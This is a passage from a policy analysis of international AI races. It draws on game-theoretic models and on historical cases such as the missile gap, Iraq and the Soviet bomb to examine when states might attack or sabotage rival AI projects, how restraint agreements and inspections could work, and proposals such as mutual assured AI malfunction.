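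Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination could work, but admits that governments may find these devices too strange or untested. Governments would have to trust AI with the power to punish them while methods for controlling AI were still unreliable. Each side would also have to check that its rival's device worked as described.

A time-limited deal requires less trust. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one state gains the lead before the review, the new terms will reflect that state's strength. Both states may also race to be stronger by the time of the review.

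Bostrom doubts that states will form a worldwide collaboration until they take superintelligence seriously and can see a way to build it. By then they may have a good idea of who will win, which would make collaboration harder. Bostrom therefore suggests starting with a moral norm that superintelligence should benefit everyone. A company could adopt a "windfall clause" that shares any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year. Such a promise costs almost nothing today because few companies will ever earn that much, so it is weak evidence of how a company would act with such profits.

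### When both sides expect to win

The insurance argument assumes that the two states agree on the odds. If each instead gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning the toss, each expects a 66 percent chance of prevailing in a later conflict (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), which is worth 52.8 percent of the total. Together they demand at least 105.6 percent, so no division satisfies both, even if a court could enforce it. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once each side puts its own chance of winning the toss above about 66 percent.

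This optimism doesn't lead either state to attack now, because both agree that they are evenly matched today and that a conflict would bring each only 40 percent. Each prefers to wait because it expects to win the toss. They therefore miss the chance to reach an agreement before the toss, and one of them later finds that its expectation was wrong.

Two governments that are both confident of winning might still insure each other against defeat if they fear it enough. In Forethought's model, each risk-averse side prefers an equal split to the gamble unless it puts its own chance of winning above 92 percent.

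Experience can correct optimism. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve, so private information poorly explains why such wars continue. AI rivals get no comparable test until one of them uses its systems against the other.

If new evidence corrects the states' optimism and convinces both that the same one will win, they no longer disagree about the odds, but the likely loser now has a reason to attack. Powell points out that better information did not bring Britain and Germany closer to a settlement in the 1930s. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made growing concessions. As it learned more, it became convinced that he wanted more than it would give.

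### When effort changes the odds

States can influence who wins an AI race, unlike the coin toss in the example. There, a state can secure 72 percent of the total by force if it wins and 8 percent if it loses. If the surplus is divided in the same way in both cases, winning is worth an extra 64 percent of the total. Suppose each state can raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points by investing 5 percent of the total. That increase is worth 6.4 percent, so both make the investment. Their efforts cancel out, so the odds remain even and each state has lost 5 percent.

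An agreement to split power equally would end the race for the lead if it were certain to hold, because a state's share would no longer depend on who won. If states expected the winner to break the agreement, they would keep racing, perhaps in secret after signing it.

Uncertainty about a rival's position can drive a race even when the rival is far behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the example of the atomic bomb in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The United States pressed ahead partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

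### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

Besides spending money to get ahead, states may skip safety precautions, which puts everyone at risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team whose AI works is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams.

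Capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions can make up for even the largest possible difference in capability. When μ is larger, cutting corners matters less. With two teams and an enmity of 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
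| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. At larger values of μ, the winner is therefore unlikely to have taken risks, because a weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, and two strong teams may be just as close as two weak ones.

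In his book, Bostrom concludes from this model that more information always makes the race worse. The paper's conclusion is more qualified, because more information can sometimes lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent if teams know only their own capability but 42 percent if they know everyone's. The risk is zero if they know no one's, including their own.

The model leaves no room for luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it. In their version, a state with net performance k₁ beats a rival with k₂ with probability

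e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m is how "decisive" the race is. If one state leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is about 52 percent at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and over 99 percent at m = 50. In a less decisive race, cutting corners buys little extra chance of victory, so states usually take fewer risks.

Knowing neither side's capability is again never more dangerous than knowing only one's own. Whether it is safer for states to know their rival's capability too depends on how decisive the race is. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, this openness is safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Openness may lead a distant laggard to give up the race, but it leads close rivals to cut corners on safety. As decisiveness falls, close rivals become much more careful, and the benefit of discouraging distant laggards outweighs the added risk from close rivals.

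Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its own programme. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Secrecy had intensified a race that honest disclosure might have slowed. But most of the American build-up, to over 1,000 missiles by 1965, came after the United States had discovered its mistake, so misjudgement cannot explain all of it.

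In both models, safety slows a developer down. Brundage questioned this assumption in a comment included in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. If customers prefer safe AI, or if safety research also makes AI more useful, a race would not necessarily push safety to the minimum.

The models also don't let states attack each other or sign agreements, so their results concern accidents, not preventive action. *The IAEA Solution* does model a pact, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, this depends on how far ahead the leader is. States that know who is ahead can therefore sometimes make a deal that suits both.

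Real restraint agreements need inspectors, who may learn which state is ahead while checking for cheating. If they find that one state could break out much faster than the other, they may give the slower state the early signal that caused the attack in the coin-toss example. This danger would be smaller if inspectors reported only whether each side was within the agreed limits, but a state would then find it harder to tell how much it would lose if its rival withdrew.

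## Uncertainty about how large the shift is and whether it has begun

A state may doubt that its rival's lead in AI will ever change the odds of a conflict. This doubt about the size of the shift usually makes it slower to attack. A state that is sure AI could change the odds may still not know whether its rival has secretly started the project that would do so, and that uncertainty can lead it to attack a rival that has done nothing.

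### How strongly a state has to believe in the shift

Suppose a state thinks that AI will raise its rival's chance of winning a conflict by Δ with probability q, and will otherwise change nothing. The expected rise is qΔ, so for very patient states Powell's condition becomes

qΔ > d/(1 − d).

If a conflict would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the right-hand side is 0.25. Fear of a 50-point rise then rules out a deal only if the state thinks the rise is more than 50 percent likely. The table gives the corresponding limit for other cases.

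| Feared rise in the rival's chance of winning | Conflict destroys 10% | Conflict destroys 20% | Conflict destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37% | 83% | No belief is strong enough |
| 0.5 | 22% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.67 | 17% | 37% | 64% |

Doubt restrains leaders because an attack brings certain losses now, while the loss it would prevent may never come. A government that saw a 40 percent chance of a 50-point rise could still accept a deal at d = 0.2. If it expected its rival to take the whole surplus from avoiding conflict, a much smaller chance would be enough to make it attack.

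Doubt also makes sabotage less attractive. In the earlier example, the saboteur was sure that its rival's chance of winning would rise to 0.7, and it had to delay that rise by about eight months to cover its own losses. If it thought the rise only 25 percent likely, it would need a delay of about 32 months.

A state that doesn't know which technology comes next has even less reason to attack. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) notes that most new military technologies change the balance of power only modestly. Suppose a rival is equally likely to acquire any of ten technologies next, and one would raise its chance of winning by 50 points and the others by 2 points each. The expected rise is about 7 points, far below the limit of 25. If everyone learned that the powerful technology was next, the expected rise would be 50 points. Bas and Coe therefore expect more preventive wars when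 states know what the next important weapon is. The same reasoning applies to governments that believe advanced AI is that weapon, even if they are wrong.

### Waiting for proof

Uncertainty restrains a state much less when the state is sure that a shift is coming and unsure only about when. In Bas and Coe's model, one state has a new weapon and its rival has some chance of acquiring it each year.

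Suppose 100 a year is at stake, δ is 0.96, and a war would cost each side 10 a year from then on. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but would have only a 20 percent chance once its rival had the weapon. Attacking now gives it an average of 60 a year, worth 1,500 today. If its rival hands over all 100 this year and still lacks the weapon next year, the declining state can attack then and get a total worth 1,540 today, a gain of 40. But if the rival acquires the weapon in the meantime, the declining state can get no more than 30 a year after this year, which makes its total 720 lower than the 1,540. Waiting is therefore better than attacking now only if the chance that the rival acquires the weapon within the year is below 40/720, or about 5.6 percent.

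This figure is far below the 50 percent in the earlier example because the state faces the risk again every year. A state that waits four years at a 5 percent risk per year is behaving sensibly, but it will be too late nearly one time in five.

Bas and Coe use this reasoning to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of 1951 or 1952, but it came in 1949. Analysts had underestimated how much Soviet spies had learned, and some believed that the United States controlled the supply of the necessary material. The United States began a large military build-up only after the test, and completed it in about two years. Bas and Coe argue that it could have prepared for war earlier but thought it still had time.

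Other scholars think the United States held back because a war would have cost too much, or because an unprovoked attack would have been immoral. Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot show which explanation is right, since a government that expected several more years would also have had little reason to prepare for war.

Governments may find it even harder to tell when to act against a rival's AI programme than against a nuclear programme, which has a recognisable final step, the first test. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a commentary by a RAND researcher, expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify a war, and gives the lack of an obvious threshold for attack as one reason. A cautious government might therefore keep waiting for clearer evidence until its rival was too strong to attack.

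### What would make leaders attack

How large leaders believe the shift to be is only one factor in their decision whether to act preventively. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) offers a wider framework. Its four variables, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes them from a later version of the paper in *Import AI 430*, are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the various preventive strategies would work, their costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

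The expected shift depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. A laggard may think it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly, but may expect a permanent disadvantage if AI improves itself and changes the military balance within months.

How well an attack would work depends on how AI developers build their systems. A project that relied on a few giant data centres would give an attacker a few valuable targets, so Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres. To justify a limited strike that had only an even chance of stopping the project, a state would need to be twice as confident that the project was dangerous as it would if the strike were certain to work. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in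 the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

The main drawback of attacking is the risk of a general war, and an attacker that expected one would gain little by avoiding defeat in an AI race. Leaders who already expect a war, or extreme demands from a stronger rival, have less to lose by fighting early. A government that thinks it could live with a stronger rival might accept the same shift in power.

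Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely overall. They think preventive attacks are most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops AGI first. Both the original paper and its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, find an attack relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one.

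The four variables suggest why. A state that already has AGI has seen what AGI can do, so it is less uncertain about what a rival would gain from it. Its AI may also make an attack more effective and less costly. A laggard trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on weaker evidence and with weaker means.

In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes in northern New Zealand acquired muskets from European traders before tribes further south did, and then fought wars far bloodier than earlier ones. Bas and Coe interpret these as preventive wars, because the northern tribes expected the traders to reach their rivals soon. The United States, by contrast, let its nuclear monopoly end without a war. The tribes could attack with little harm to themselves, while the United States faced an enemy with a large army and thought the danger was years away. A war over AGI between nuclear powers would also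 harm the attacker greatly, but the country with the advantage might not believe it had years to wait.

### Belief, disbelief and hype

Leaders act on their beliefs about AI, as Karl Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, so hype alone can make an attack more likely. If company announcements led a government to put the chance of a 50-point shift at 60 percent instead of 30, that would take it past the limit at d = 0.2 even if the technology had not changed.

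Mueller therefore advises a state that leads the race not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. The US government can only partly follow this advice, because AI companies and their supporters speak louder than it does and have a financial interest in high expectations. Clark asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, since doing so could make an attack more likely. Clark notes that most people would immediately reject keeping policymakers uninformed, but does not think this settles the question.

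Mueller also gives reasons why China's leaders might stay calm. They might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and use them better. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. But Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, so a company's formal independence may do little to reassure China's leaders.

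At present, states probably refrain from attacking rivals' AI projects more because they doubt that AI will shift power much than because they fear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

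A government that does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to attack a rival over it, but relying on this disbelief has two drawbacks. First, it may end suddenly. A sceptical government does not prepare for a shift it considers imaginary, so a dramatic demonstration could leave it with few options besides giving in or attacking. Second, disbelief weakens the case for a restraint agreement, because a sceptical government has no reason to accept limits on its own research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that the same complacency may lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

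### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest study how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that any measures available today could fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and would want to use it to trample others.

A real rival might doubt whether AI can bring such an advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample anyone. Patell and Guest argue that each doubt reduces the reassurance the United States must offer, because it only has to keep the perceived danger below the level at which its rival would attack.

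They give no figures, but the probability-weighted threshold shows how this could work. Suppose a rival would attack if it thought the chance of trampling was above 50 percent.

| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the US gets it, if so | The rival stays below 50% if it thinks the chance that the US would use it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 62% |
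| 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 70% | 70% | Any chance is low enough |

In the last row, the United States does not need to offer any reassurance, because the other two doubts already bring the danger down to 49 percent. But a single piece of news could remove both doubts. If an American company's AI began improving itself rapidly, a rival would become more confident that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was about to get it. The United States would then need to earn far more trust than before and would have little time to do so.

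Trust may also decline as power grows, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. A rival might believe that the current American government does not want to dominate anyone, yet expect its aims to change once it can, or expect a later government to have different aims. Promises and sacrifices made today are weak evidence about either possibility.

The calculation also leaves out the fear that a stronger United States could demand better terms on trade, Taiwan or AI itself, even if it never threatened anyone's survival. Fearon thinks declining states mainly fear this kind of demand. Measures against trampling would not prevent it, though a rival is less likely to risk nuclear war over such demands than over its survival.

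### A project that may not exist

In the cases discussed so far, the declining state knew what its rival was doing and was uncertain only about the result. In *Known Unknowns*, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) consider a rival that chooses whether to build up its strength and may be able to hide that choice.

If everyone would be able to see a build-up, it does not happen. The declining state would attack as soon as the build-up began, provided the expected shift was large enough to make an attack worthwhile. The rival knows this and does not start building, so the threat alone keeps the peace.

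This outcome is no longer stable if the rival can hide its project. If the declining state never attacked, the rival would gain by building in secret. If the rival always built, the declining state would always attack, and building would be pointless. But if the rival never built, the declining state would have no reason to attack, and the rival could start building again. Neither side can be predictable, so the rival sometimes builds in secret, and the declining state sometimes attacks without knowing whether the rival has done so.

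In an invented example, two states each hold 50 out of 100. A secret project costs the rising state 20 and raises that state's share to 80 if it succeeds. An attack stops any project and leaves the declining state with 40 and the rising state with 20, minus whatever the rising state spent on the project.

The declining state loses 10 by attacking a rival that has no project and gains 20 by attacking one that does, so it is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when it thinks there is a one in three chance of a project. The rising state gains 10 from a project that escapes attack and loses 20 from one that is attacked, so it is indifferent about starting a project when it expects an attack one time in three. In the only stable outcome, the rising state starts a project a third of the time and the declining state attacks a third of the time. Two out of three attacks then hit a state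 that has no project.

Such mistakes become more common when attacking does less harm to the attacker. If attacking left the declining state with 45, it would attack whenever it thought the chance of a project was above one in six. The rising state would then build less often, and five out of six attacks would hit a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their own model. If AI made sabotage easy and effective, states that were honouring an agreement might be sabotaged more often.

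Debs and Monteiro's main case is Iraq. Weapons inspectors left the country in 1998 and returned only in late 2002. The United States, which expected a quick victory, invaded in March 2003 and found no active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. In their account, a powerful state may rationally attack on ambiguous evidence to keep a rival from learning that hidden programmes go unpunished. This explanation requires the US government to have been truly unsure, so it is weaker to the extent that officials had already decided on war and overstated the evidence.

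Imperfect monitoring can restore deterrence. Suppose inspectors in the example discover a project with some probability, never raise a false alarm, and always trigger an attack when they find one. A project is then worth 60 to the rising state if they miss it and nothing if they find it, compared with 50 for holding back. Any chance of discovery above one in six deters the project, and the declining state no longer has a reason to attack on suspicion. The required chance of discovery rises with the value of a successful project, and would be nine in ten if that value were 500.

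### What a rival can see of AI progress

Outsiders can see much of the equipment behind AI. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and need a lot of electricity. Trade data and company accounts show roughly how many advanced chips exist and who bought them, although smuggling and remote rental make it harder to tell who has the chips and who uses them. Anyone can test a released model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's.

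Outsiders can see much less of what developers do with their equipment than of the equipment itself. Developers may use a data centre to serve paying customers one month and to train a dangerous model the next. Internal models and new algorithms leave no trace outside the company.

These blind spots could hide a large shift. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing a little over 2.5-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips could match that rival by using secret algorithms two and a half years ahead, but an observer who counted only chips would think the developer was far behind.

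Inspections could reveal more about a state's military AI, but in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems look alike and often use the same technology, so a state could disguise military work as commercial work. Inspections thorough enough to detect this would expose the state's algorithms, training data and how its armed forces use AI. A rival could use this information to find military weaknesses or steal industrial secrets.

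Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Such markers would help rivals observe openly deployed weapons, but would be less useful for detecting a secret attempt to build a much more capable general-purpose model, because a state building one in secret would have no reason to mark it.

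By Debs and Monteiro's logic, an agreement that limits large data centres is easier to enforce than one that limits algorithms, because inspectors can verify limits on data centres. But as algorithms become more efficient, the same limit on data centres restrains AI development less.

China may also know more about American AI projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones. IAPS expects American projects to be too poorly secured to keep China from following their technical progress. If so, China might have less reason than the United States to attack over a project that doesn't exist, but it would also learn of a real one sooner.

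### When openness calms and when it alarms

Suppose a state will attack if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that its rival is about to gain a dangerous advantage. If it puts the chance at 30 percent, it holds back. Full disclosure by the rival would then raise the chance of an attack from zero to 30 percent, because the state would attack if it learned the danger was real. If the state instead puts the chance at 60 percent, it will attack without further evidence, and full disclosure would lower the chance of an attack from 100 to 60 percent. Openness therefore tends to make an attack more likely when a state doubts the danger and less likely when it already believes in it.

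This calculation assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever the observer learns. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, where the rival keeps trying to get a new weapon, an observer with a perfect view of its progress can wait until the last moment to attack. The observer's reason to attack is strongest then, because it knows that the shift will otherwise happen. The rival therefore has good reason to hide its progress.

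When the rival can stop, discovery need not lead to an attack, because a state that learns of a dangerous project can demand that it end and check that it has. Openness can also prove that no project exists, something Iraq never proved to Washington's satisfaction. Openness is most useful to a restraint agreement when it shows whether each side is doing something it could still give up. A declining state that learns only that AI research is accelerating everywhere has nothing specific to demand.

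Better monitoring can still backfire. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that observes a rival's nuclear programme imperfectly and attacks only when the programme seems close to success. They find that improved monitoring may encourage states to start programmes. One possible reason is that a state confident of getting a warning can tolerate a rival's early work, which makes it safer for the rival to begin. In AI, a government might similarly tolerate research just short of an agreed limit because it trusted its monitoring, and its rival could then need only one new algorithm to cross that limit.

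Openness about a project's progress also helps anyone who wants to attack it. Mueller warns that sharing technology and information may reduce a rival's suspicion but make an attack easier. Some measures avoid this conflict. Backup data centres make an attack less useful without threatening anyone, and better methods for tracing cyberattacks make it harder to strike anonymously. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritise such resilience over winning or slowing the race. Resilience helps even if a rival still believes that AGI will be decisive, because it reduces what an attack could achieve.

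## When the incentive to defect peaks

A declining state that expects no lasting peace must choose between attacking now and enjoying a few more years of peace before fighting with worse odds. A leader that intends to break a restraint agreement also has to choose when to act, but its choice depends on how quickly others would notice and respond.

### The best time to attack

In the model that Krainin (2015) uses to show how slow growth can add up to a war, the war may come only after a delay. Each year, the declining state compares what another year of peace is worth with the war value it would lose by waiting. The rising state can hand over at most the whole of that year's benefits, worth 1. If Dₜ is the declining state's war value in year t, it waits as long as

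Dₜ − δDₜ₊₁ ≤ 1.

For a war whose winner takes whatever the fighting has not destroyed, this becomes

δΔ ≤ (1 − δ)[p + d/(1 − d)],

where p is the rising state's chance of winning this year and Δ is how much that chance will grow by next year.

Suppose the rise is S-shaped, slow at first, then steep, then slow again. The path below is invented, but the other values are unchanged: 100 a year at stake, δ at 0.96, and a war that destroys a fifth of the total.

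| Year | Rising state's chance of winning | Declining state's war value | War value it loses by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1,400 | 75 |
| 2 | 31% | 1,380 | 94 |
| 3 | 33% | 1,340 | 150 |
| 4 | 38% | 1,240 | 280 |
| 5 | 50% | 1,000 | 386 |
| 6 | 68% | 640 | 256 |
| 7 | 80% | 400 | 112 |
| 8 | 85% | 300 | 50 |
| 9 | 87% | 260 | 30 |
| 10 | 88% | 240 | – |

Even in year 1, no deal can last, because the best credible peace is worth 1,223 to the declining state and an attack is worth 1,400. But the declining state loses only 75 by waiting a year, which the rising state can make up out of that year's 100. The same is true in year 2, so the first two years are calm, but this is no evidence that the peace will last. In year 3, the declining state would lose 150 by waiting, more than the rising state has to give, so it attacks.

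At that point the rising state would still lose a war two times out of three. Its advantage is greatest in year 10, but by then the declining state has hardly anything left to protect by fighting. The danger therefore depends on how fast power is shifting. The attack comes at the start of the fastest period, though, because the declining state can see the rapid shift ahead. A government that was slow to notice it might attack in year 4 or 5 instead.

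The formula also shows that the same speed is more dangerous early on. When the rising state's chance of winning is 31 percent, growth of 2.3 percentage points in a year is enough to make the declining state defect rather than wait, whereas at 85 percent it takes 4.6 points.

This applies only when a lasting deal is impossible. If the rise had stopped for good at 50 percent, the 12-point jump after year 4 could have passed peacefully, because the rising state could also have promised its rival a good share in later years.

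A declining state that can sabotage its rival can wait a little longer for better evidence than one whose only option is war, but not until the steep part of the rival's rise is nearly over. Suppose sabotage would delay the rest of that rise by a year, and the two states divide 100 units of value each year according to their odds of winning a war. The delay would be worth about 48 units to the declining state in year 3, 45 in year 4 and only 8 in year 7.

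### How long a cheater has to stay hidden

A leader's incentive to cheat depends on how its breakout time compares with the time others need to detect the project and respond. Suppose inspectors have a 15 percent chance of finding a secret project in any given month. A project that takes twelve months escapes notice 14 percent of the time (0.85¹²), while one that takes three months does so 61 percent of the time. The 15 percent rate is illustrative, since nobody has measured how well inspectors would do.

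| Breakout time | 5% chance of detection a month | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| 3 months | 86% | 61% | 34% |
| 6 months | 74% | 38% | 12% |
| 12 months | 54% | 14% | 1% |

To catch three-month projects as reliably as twelve-month ones, inspectors would have to raise their monthly chance of success from 15 to 48 percent.

Detection helps only if there is still time to act on it. If governments need three months to agree on a response and carry it out, a twelve-month project has to stay hidden for only nine, and its chance of success rises from 14 to 23 percent. A three-month project would succeed even if inspectors found it on the first day, so its owner could withdraw from the agreement openly instead of hiding the project.

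In an earlier example, a leader stood to gain 25 from a secret project that stayed hidden and to lose 60 if inspectors found it. With a three-month breakout and an instant response, the leader would lose about 8 on average by cheating. If the response took a month, the leader would gain about 1. A bigger prize makes longer projects worth the risk. If success were worth 200 instead of 25, the leader would gain by cheating even if the project had to stay hidden for nine months.

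Breakout time is shorter when progress is faster and when the agreed limit is closer to the threshold the agreement is meant to keep states from reaching. If the limit allows 1/M of the inputs needed to cross the threshold, and a project's inputs grow by a factor of G a year, breakout takes 12 × (log M / log G) months.

| Inputs needed to cross, relative to the limit | 3.3-fold growth a year | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
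|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 46 months | 24 months | 12 months |

These times are rough, not least because a state that already owned enough chips could start a much larger training run at once.

A wide margin gives inspectors more time, but it also makes states give up more useful AI, which increases what the leader could gain by leaving. The margin also shrinks if research continues. With algorithmic efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, a limit on computing power set at a tenth of what the threshold initially required would, after about two and a half years, allow enough to reach it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect better hardware and algorithms to make any regime based on deterrence temporary. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve the original breakout time,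 while the leader might be pressing to raise it.

### Which AI thresholds matter

The automation of AI research could begin a period of rapid shifts in power. Later advances may then arrive much faster, even though the automation itself gives a state no new weapon. A more directly military threshold would be AI that can locate a rival's nuclear submarines and launchers, or disable the networks that run the rival's power grid and military command. By the time a state crossed that threshold, the value the rival could expect from a war would already be falling.

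Under the timing rule, a laggard therefore has the most reason to act around the research threshold, while the laggard is still strong. At that point it also has the weakest evidence that the leader's work will ever change the odds of a conflict.

Hacking has advanced more visibly than the other military abilities. AI has broken into a British test network that nobody was watching, but disabling a country's power grid would be considerably harder. Fearon doubts that any AI could make a disarming nuclear strike reliable.

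Anthropic announced in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the test for AI-accelerated research progress in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists the test's three conditions: Anthropic must be making as much progress in one year as it would make in two at its baseline pace, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

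The policy allows the company to "observe or expect" such a doubling, and Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The policy also covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, and the company says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that.

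The date of the crossing is hard to establish even with inside information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the figures in Anthropic's private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The possible dates are still almost four months apart, longer than the three-month breakout in the example.

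More access might not have settled the matter. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Benchmark scores arrive late because they measure finished models.

A foreign government now knows that a leading American company expects AI to speed up its research considerably. It does not know by how much, when or with which models, because the filing omits these details and Anthropic withheld its forecasts from METR's public assessment. A rival that assumes the worst therefore has no public evidence that could correct that assumption.

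OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, fifteen months from now. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, and that its reasons for building one are not reasons to pursue rapid self-improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June that AI able to build its own successors without human direction had not arrived but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to Fortune (2026), they also urged an industrywide pause.

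A laggard that believes a company's public target date may treat it as a deadline, because the laggard can no longer assume that many years remain. But the company may miss its target, and it has commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

### Threatening to disable a project before it crosses

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which would turn a lagging state's temptation to sabotage its rival into a source of restraint. States could begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres.

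The name recalls the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War, but that doctrine threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM means striking first at a project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore rejects the objection, based on comparing the two, that a victim might not know who had attacked it. A state has less reason to build something it expects to lose, whoever destroys it. The paper presents MAIM as a way to hold off a dangerous project for some years, until states can set up arrangements they can verify.

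The case that sabotage would work depends on present conditions. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow them down.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's research, in which AI assists people. The timing rule supports putting the line there, at the start of the steep stretch, where sabotage still has most of its value. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to help negotiations. Wary states would not accept a voluntary halt without some means to detect and stop violations, and the risk of sabotage would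 give them a reason to let inspectors in.

Critics object that the line between assisted and autonomous research is vague. By June, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, according to Fortune, while OpenAI's researchers still chose which ideas to pursue. If people hand over such decisions one at a time, there may be no single day when assisted research becomes autonomous.

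Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a word like "AGI" would be too empty to deter anyone, and want continuing talks to make the line clearer. But the comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect, because both sides would know if a power grid had gone down, while a company could hand its research over to AI without any outward sign.

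One objection is that rivals cannot see each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. R1's developers credited better algorithms, which are harder to track than chips. The commentary also describes a possible false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Better spying would reduce such mistakes, but a spy who can follow a project closely can often steal from it too.

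Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of acting on what states see depends more on good visibility than a policy of restraint does.

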